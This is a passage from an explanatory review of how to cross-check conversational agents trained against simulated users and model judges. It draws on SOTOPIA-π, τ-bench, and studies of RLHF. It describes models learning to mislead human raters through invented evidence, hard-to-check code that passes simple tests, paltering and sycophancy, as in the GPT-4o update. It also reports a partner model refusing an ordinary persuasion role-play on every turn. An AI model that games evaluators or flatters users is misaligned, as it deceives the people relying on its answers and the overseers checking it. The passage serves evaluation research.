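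The simulators were much less accurate about the size of the gains. The assistant trained with plain role-play still scored 12 points higher than the untrained assistant with the fine-tuned simulator, but people showed no detectable preference for it. The score gains can be roughly converted into win rates for comparison. The published confidence intervals and the test set of about 18,000 conversations imply that single scores have a standard deviation of roughly 28 points for both the role-play-trained and untrained assistants, and about 21 points for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the role-play-trained assistant's gain of 12.0 points would mean a win rate of about 62% over the untrained assistant, and the other trained assistant's gain of 21.6 points would mean about 73%. The actual win rates with people were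 50.6% and 58.1%.

The evaluator may account for part of the difference. The cross-simulator scores appear to come from the two LLM judges that supplied the training reward, so only the partner changed. In the user study, people replaced both the partner and the evaluator. On WildBench, which used different judges, the assistant trained with plain role-play had only a small advantage (55.4%), closer to the human result. Some of its 12-point gain could therefore come from errors specific to the training judges, which changing the partner cannot remove.

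The design of the user study may also have made the assistants look more alike. Each conversation continued from the preferred response, so both assistants shared the same history. If one asked a useful question in the first turn, the other could use the answer in the second. The study compared individual responses within a shared conversation, while the simulator scores covered whole conversations with a single assistant. The user study also included only writing tasks, whereas the simulated conversations covered the full range of requests in the chat collection.

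On this evidence, a large loss with a new simulator is a useful warning, as it was for the assistant trained with plain role-play. A gain that partly survives the change of simulator is much weaker evidence that people will notice an improvement.

### Nine unseen simulators

Phan and colleagues tested transfer with more partners. They trained an 8-billion-parameter agent on five kinds of task, including travel planning and changing someone's mind, and tested it on these and three others. One version trained with GPT-5.5 playing the user, and another with MIMESIS-9B, a simulator they had trained on human conversations and on people's notes about why they wrote each message. In the tests, nine models that had not been training partners played the user.

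The untrained agent averaged 18.5 across the nine partners, the agent trained with GPT-5.5 averaged 26.1 and the agent trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher than the one trained with GPT-5.5 with every partner, by 1.5 to 4.6 points.

"Unseen" partners can still be related to the training partner. MIMESIS appears to share training data and tasks with Osim-8B, one of the test partners, and GPT-5.6 comes from the same company as GPT-5.5. These connections don't seem to explain the result. The average advantage was 3.4 points both with the five frontier models and with the four simulators that other projects had released. It was 4.3 points with GPT-5.6, even though one might have expected the agent trained with GPT-5.5 to do unusually well there.

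This comparison shows which training partner produced the better agent, but not how much of either agent's gain depended on its training partner. Measuring that would require each agent's score with its own training partner, which Phan and colleagues do not publish. They also did not test the agents with people, and they warn that simulators from different model families may share biases.

On the persuasion task, the agent trained with GPT-5.5 scored lower than the untrained agent with all eight partners that completed the task, which the averages don't show. With GPT-5.6, for example, it scored 45.2 and the untrained agent scored 57.5. Persuasion was one of the training tasks, so this could be severe overfitting to GPT-5.5, or training may have failed to improve persuasion with any partner. The score with GPT-5.5 would distinguish these explanations, but it is missing. The agent trained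 with MIMESIS scored higher than the untrained agent with four of the eight partners, lower with three and the same with one.

### A partner that refuses its role

The persuasion task required the ninth partner, Claude Opus 5, to hold an opinion, consider the agent's argument and report whether its opinion had changed. It returned an empty refusal on all 672 turns that Phan and colleagues examined. Each time, the program inserted the stock reply "I'm having trouble understanding your argument right now", left the opinion unchanged and gave the agent a reward of zero. Claude Sonnet 5 answered the same request normally.

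All five agents, including the untrained one, therefore scored 0.00 with Claude Opus 5. Subtracting the baseline does not solve the problem, because the agent trained with MIMESIS gained 13.1 points in persuasion with the simulator Ditto-8B and 0 − 0 = 0 with Claude Opus 5. Someone who saw only these two gains would conclude that the improvement had vanished with a new partner, although no persuasion had taken place with that partner. Phan and colleagues explain the zeros but still include them in the average for Claude Opus 5. The advantage of MIMESIS over GPT-5.5 is also smallest with Claude Opus 5, possibly in part because the persuasion task could not show any difference.

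Occasional refusals are more likely to mislead the tester than zeros in every row, because they are harder to notice and may depend on what the policy says. Suppose the baseline and the trained policy both average 50 when the partner replies. If the partner refuses in 10% of the baseline's conversations and 40% of the policy's, and every refusal counts as zero, their averages fall to 45 and 30, and the policy appears to be 15 points worse. Excluding the refused conversations removes this difference, but it also removes useful information if the policy caused the refusals by becoming more aggressive. The tester should report the refusal rate for each model separately and read some of the refused conversations.

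### Matching the difficulty of real users

A replacement partner should be about as difficult as the people it represents. One way to check this is to run the same agent with both. When Phan and colleagues did this, they found that using frontier models as the partner raised the agent's success rate by about 20 points. With simulators built for the purpose, the agent's success rate was always within 10.3 points of its rate with people.

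A simulator can match an agent's overall success rate with real users and still be wrong at each level of difficulty. Suppose the agent succeeds with real users on 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, in equal numbers. A simulator that produces 65% on both has the correct average but is off by 25 points on each. Phan and colleagues therefore use a method from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, the study that compared simulators with 451 people. They group tasks by difficulty and average the absolute differences between simulated and human success rates. This error was 6.9 points for MIMESIS-9B and 18.8 points for GPT-5.5.

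Role-playing models tend to be too helpful, and making them less cooperative can correct this. Phan and colleagues identified 13 realistic behaviours in conversations where people had explained their thoughts. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated. Others included adding requirements after the assistant had made progress and refusing to answer a clarifying question. A third of the relevant training for the simulator, MIMESIS, imposed none of these behaviours, so that it would not always be difficult.

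A replacement partner can overcorrect by being too uncooperative. In one retail task, the user wanted a cheaper desk lamp and was reluctant to share personal information. The real person asked why the shop needed a name and postcode, then gave them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave the details without objecting. MIMESIS-9B refused to identify itself and eventually asked for a transfer, so the agent could not complete the order. A policy's failure with such a partner is weak evidence of how skilled it is. Before using a difficult partner, the tester should check that a competent agent, or a person in the agent's role, can still complete the task.

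Frontier models can also be more critical than real users. In one conversation, an assistant told an English learner that it had corrected missing commas, but it had not added them. The learner thanked the assistant and moved on. When asked to continue as the learner, all three frontier models pointed out the mistake. In a cross-check, a partner this attentive would expose false statements that many people would accept, which could make a misleading policy look less effective than it would be in use.

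### Choosing partners that differ

Giving the same model a new prompt may not change the partner enough. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the assistant trained with plain role-play kept 98% of its gain when the new partner was the same role-player with real opening messages, but 60% when the partner was the fine-tuned simulator. A tester who tried only the new role-play setup would have missed the larger loss. Using a larger model does not reliably help either. When Suh and colleagues trained assistants with larger and more capable role-playing models, WildBench results did not improve significantly. However, enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate over the untrained assistant from 68.4% to 75.0%.

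Research on cooperative games offers other ways to build a varied group of partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes Fictitious Co-Play, which collects partners from several training runs and from different points within each run. The early versions represent weaker players and the later ones stronger players. A related method, CoMeDi, searches for partners that play badly with one another, and includes a safeguard against players that deliberately sabotage the game. These methods generate partners for training, but could also supply them for a test. For negotiation, a tester could include early checkpoints of a simulated buyer along with the finished one, and check that different buyers lead to different conversations.

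Partners trained on human data are the most promising choice in these experiments. Li and colleagues describe a project that reversed the roles in 384,000 existing conversations, so that the model learned to write the human's messages. Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator also learned when to end a conversation, whereas their role-players almost never ended one.

A realistic style does not guarantee a useful partner. Suh and colleagues compared nine measures of how closely simulated messages resembled human ones with the quality of the assistants trained on them. Similar meaning, similar message length and correct decisions about when to stop broadly matched the ranking of the assistants, but average word length and capitalisation did not. Suh and colleagues advise against relying on any one of these measures and recommend testing how a simulator affects the assistant.

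Models fitted to human play can also miss some of the ways people behave. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found this in Overcooked when it compared such models with real players on each player's share of the deliveries and of the onions put in the pot. A policy that works with every fitted partner could therefore still fail with people who play unusually.

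The gaps may grow as the policy changes. Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator was trained on how people responded to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A new policy may write things that those assistants never wrote, where the simulator's predictions are less reliable, and the policy can learn to exploit the errors. One remedy they propose is to start from a real conversation and simulate only a few more turns. In a cross-check, this keeps the simulator closer to the kind of conversation it was trained on, but it also shortens the part that the policy controls. This approach could test how Ana handles a buyer who is already impatient, but not whether her opening made him impatient. To test that, the policy has to hold the conversation from the start, even though the simulator may become less realistic as the conversation continues.

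## Human raters and human partners

In the cross-check, people can replace the evaluator by rating transcripts of conversations between models, or replace the partner by talking to the model being tested. Both are called human evaluation, but they reveal different faults.

| What training taught Ana | A person who reads the transcript | A person who plays Ben |
|---|---|---|
| To repeat her price until an agreeable partner gives in | Misses it, because the recorded partner accepted | Finds it by refusing or leaving |
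| To pad her replies while still selling for 170 | Can see that she missed her goal of 180 | Finds the replies tedious, but doesn't know her goal |
| To confide a secret in order to seem friendly | Sees the leak, if the instructions list her secrets | May simply enjoy the confidence |
| To lie about the bicycle's condition | Needs facts from outside the transcript | Finds out after the sale, if at all |

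When a person talks to the policy and then rates it, as in Suh and colleagues' study with 283 people, the partner and the evaluator both change at once. A tester can separate the two changes without collecting new conversations. The training evaluator scores the same conversations, so that only the partner differs from training, and a second group of people reads and rates them.

### SOTOPIA-π: two verdicts on the same conversations

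*SOTOPIA-π* (2024) gave an early warning about model evaluators. Mistral-7B, a small open model, first imitated conversations that GPT-4 had held with itself, and then the best of its own conversations. At both stages, GPT-4's scores for goal completion determined which conversations Mistral-7B learned from. In the tests, each model talked with GPT-3.5, and both GPT-4 and human raters scored the same 28 conversations per model, two from each of the 14 hard scenarios.

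| Model | GPT-4's goal score | Human goal score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| After imitating GPT-4 | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| After imitating GPT-4, then itself | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

Training raised the agent's score by 2.46 points when GPT-4 rated it and by 1.40 when people did, a ratio of 0.57. GPT-4 scored the trained agent almost as high as itself, while people scored it about a point below GPT-4. Unlike in the SOTOPIA-RL study, GPT-4 and people rated the same conversations, so the disagreement can't come from people having read harder ones. The gain in human ratings is still uncertain, since the published significance test implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 2.9.

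Most of the extra overrating appeared when the model imitated GPT-4. GPT-4 may favour text that resembles its own, but it overrated its own conversations by only 0.64. The small model may have learned GPT-4's style more easily than its skill.

GPT-4 and human raters gave almost the same average gain across the seven SOTOPIA dimensions, 0.92 and 0.91 respectively. People saw larger improvements than GPT-4 did in believability, relationship and social rules, and smaller ones in goal completion, knowledge and material benefits. Their ratings fell furthest short of GPT-4's gain in goal completion, by 1.06 points, and this was the only dimension used to select the training data. Over-optimisation would produce this pattern, although the shortfall in knowledge was nearly as large, at 0.82 points.

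The raters also scored the partner, GPT-3.5. Its goal score was 2.98 when it talked to the untrained model and 5.55 when it talked to the fully trained one, a bigger rise than the trained agent's own. SOTOPIA-π interprets this as a sign that more conversations ended in agreements that suited both sides. The agent may also have learned to concede too readily. Scoring both characters takes little extra work and shows who benefits from the training.

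No human talked to the trained agents. In the original *SOTOPIA* study, people conversed with GPT-4 on hard scenarios, but GPT-4 was a general model that had not been trained on SOTOPIA's scores.

### 451 people in the customer's role

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) did use human conversation partners. The researchers used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. They recruited 451 adults online, told each which customer to play and what that customer wanted, and connected them to the same GPT-5.2 agent that 31 simulated users faced. The participants then filled in a survey about the agent. Three separate groups each worked through the 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations.

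As in Phan and colleagues' comparison, the simulated users made the agent's job easier. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29% of those written by people, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed just a name and a postcode when asked for details, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o replied in full sentences and needed three. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with a simulator. With four models fine-tuned to imitate users or human-like behaviour, its success rate was lower than with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex role-play instructions, not to greater realism.

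Telling GPT-5-mini to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. When the researchers instructed it to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back, it gave away less at the start, but the share of its turns that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. The average error in the agent's success rate, with tasks grouped by difficulty, rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

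The researchers also had models fill in the survey. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, and its own willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. It rated task success slightly lower than people did, by 0.15 points, so the paper's summary is wrong to describe simulated feedback as "uniformly more positive". The people had taken part in the conversations, while GPT-5.1 had only read them and so didn't have to wait for answers or type an order number twice. Having a group of people only read the transcripts would show how much of the gap comes from this difference.

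τ-bench has its own automatic reward, which is 1 if the shop's or airline's database ends up in the expected state and 0 otherwise. Participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0. They considered it a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those with a reward of 1. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality were distributed almost identically in the two groups. The researchers conclude that the reward is unrelated to quality as people perceive it.

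This conclusion also counts against the people's ratings as a measure of success. A customer who reads that a refund is on its way can't easily check that the agent sent it to the right card, so some of the 70.6% may be mistakes by the participants. Bodhwani and colleagues' raters were also satisfied with many conversations that had failed. Other cases may be errors in the reward, since later audits found problems with τ-bench's tasks and scoring. Others depend on what counts as success. Where participants reported that the agent had refused because of a policy and explained this clearly, the reward was 1 in 81% of cases. A cross-check of a customer-service agent needs both the ratings and the reward, because either could rise without the other.

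The researchers kept only the human conversations and surveys that passed screening by a GPT-5 judge, which may have made people look more like models than they are. In a trial on 51 conversations, the judge wrongly rejected 6 of the 40 good ones. If it tends to reject people who behave unusually, the real gap between people and simulators is wider than the published one.

### More convincing without being more correct

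Human approval is a proxy, and a policy can over-optimise it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on tasks with known answers, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained one version against a reward model fitted to human judgements of such arguments, and another against a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers. In the programming task, a model earned the reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because people who checked programs in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

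They then hired 35 readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and they were paid more for correct judgements. The last column below covers only questions that both models got wrong.

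| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. In the first row, the raters ended up wrong more often than chance.

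The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible raters can't explain the increase. The raters didn't become careless either, since readers used their full three minutes for both models and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, with fewer helper functions, so the raters depended more on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and was easier to recognise as wrong.

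When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

### The dispute over the setup

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll read the code and disagreed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). In the reading task, neither reward model saw the passage, so neither could tell a true argument from an invented one. The policy saw only the beginning of the passage, and GPT-4o judged that about 86% to 88% of these shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. When the policy can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, the policy can learn little except how to sound right.

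Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer Llama model and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They blame the missing text for all the reward hacking in the original setup, but this result suggests that the older model or the prompts also contributed.

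According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that the flaws in the reward models were intrinsic to the design, because real raters also work with limited information. The team's first author added that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other aids, and that the original paper does not mention the missing passages.

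The critics are right that the experiment can't show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. But they did not repeat the human study, retrain with the task-specific reward model, or retrain on the programming task, where they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Their criticism also doesn't invalidate the central measurement. The human raters could consult the passage, yet they accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained. So replacing a flawed model evaluator with people in the cross-check does not guarantee that a false gain will disappear. Evaluators outside this experiment often lack the decisive facts too. For example, anyone who scores Ana's transcript has never seen the bicycle.

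Language can become more misleading without containing outright errors. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the same training increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. For example, if Ana had ridden the bicycle only twice, she would be paltering if she said it had never let her down.

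### An update that users liked

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on the reactions of users, rather than hired annotators, has produced misleading behaviour in real products. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

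OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the sycophantic update passed the company's checks. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The automated evaluations looked good, as did the A/B test, which gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though their concerns were more about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. It trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts and released the update.

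An A/B test uses people as both partners and evaluators, but users' ratings had already helped to train the model, so the test reused a standard from training even if the people in it were new. If users tend to reward agreement, training on their thumbs-up data taught the policy to agree, and the policy then scored well in the A/B test for agreeing. The expert testers were closer to a replacement evaluator, because they compared the model's behaviour with a written specification and their own experience.

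The episode doesn't show that a few experts with doubts should always overrule thousands of users. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out well, or how large the A/B test gains were. Its explanation is also an early assessment and does not separate the effect of the new reward from the effects of the other changes. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and that it will give more weight to hands-on testing.

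### Getting more out of human raters

Blind rating is the easiest safeguard. SOTOPIA-π randomly assigned the tested model to one of the two characters, and raters scored both without knowing which was which. Wen and colleagues never showed a rater the same question twice, because the first answer would have helped with the second. Blinding works less well if training has changed the model's style, since a rater who has read twenty of its long replies will recognise the next one. Giving each rater only a few transcripts helps.

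Studies usually report how well raters agree, often as a kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For SOTOPIA-π's goal scores, observed agreement was 80% and kappa was 0.60. This implies a chance agreement of 50%, so the team seems to have reduced the 11-point scale to two categories. Two raters could then count as agreeing even if one gave a 6 and the other a 10. The team had also removed and replaced about 20% of the data because raters disagreed strongly, for example by more than five points on the goal. Discarding such cases raises the agreement but can remove evidence that the cross-check is meant to find, such as a disagreement that arises because one rater sees through a trick and the other doesn't. Adding a third rater is better than replacing the pair, and the report should give the agreement before any filtering.

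Raters can agree with one another and still be wrong. In Wen's programming task, two people's judgements correlated at 0.63 with each other, but people's judgements correlated at only 0.49 with actual correctness. Raters who all rely on the same shortcut will make the same mistakes, as similar language models do. To measure accuracy, a tester can mix in transcripts with known faults. These should include faults from the trained policy's own conversations, because the baseline's mistakes may be much easier to spot.

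Experts help when the task requires knowledge that other people lack, but time may matter as much. The passages in Wen's reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Reading one at 250 words a minute takes about 15 minutes, but the raters had only three. The benchmark's correct answers came from three to five people per question, who had no time limit. Wen and colleagues did not vary the raters' skill or time, so we can't tell which would have helped more. A tester can check the effect of time by giving some of the transcripts to a second group with no limit. If the gain shrinks as people take longer, it was partly due to raters being rushed.

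Raters also need a way to check facts. For Ana's sale, they should have both characters' private goals, her secrets and the bicycle's service record. Without the record, even a patient expert can't tell whether a description of the bicycle is honest.

Some faults appear only after the conversation ends. In its first statement about the withdrawn update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A better measure for a shop's agent would be whether the refund arrived and whether the customer had to contact the shop again. For Ana, it would be whether Ben still thinks a month later that he paid a fair price. These measures take time to collect, and role-play can't supply them because the participants in SOTOPIA and τ-bench never own the bicycle or need the refund.

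Since live conversations are expensive, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends first using simulators for a broad comparison of agents. It then recommends having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases, and reporting whether the agents' ranking stays the same. For the cross-check, the agents must include the baseline, and the smaller set must be large enough to detect the expected gain.

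### Agreement on ordinary outputs

Developers often justify a model judge by showing that it agrees with people, usually on outputs that nobody has optimised against the judge. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 95% of ordinary replies, but always approves of one trick that people reject. If the trick appears in 1% of the baseline's replies, overall agreement is 94%, so the flaw is easy to miss. If training raises the trick's share to 60%, agreement drops to 38%, although neither the judge nor the people have changed.

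The results from SOTOPIA-π support the same conclusion. The correlation between GPT-4's and people's goal scores was 0.76 for the untrained model and 0.58 for the fully trained one. With 28 conversations per model, chance could explain that drop, but the average amount by which GPT-4 overrated the model also grew. As with SOTOPIA-RL, the correlation alone would not show that growth.

Before Wen and colleagues trained on their programming reward, its correlation with human judgements was 0.59, against 0.63 between two people, so they could have defended it as nearly equivalent to a human rater. Training on it then produced programs that people approved more often but that were hardly any more correct. Because the reward matched people's judgements well, it also shared their tendency to approve programs that pass a few simple tests.

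Gupta and Joshi recommend checking a judge on the trained policy's own outputs. Testers who do this should publish the average difference between the judge's scores and people's scores, along with the correlation. The human raters need enough time and information to be right, because otherwise the judge may agree with them on wrong answers.
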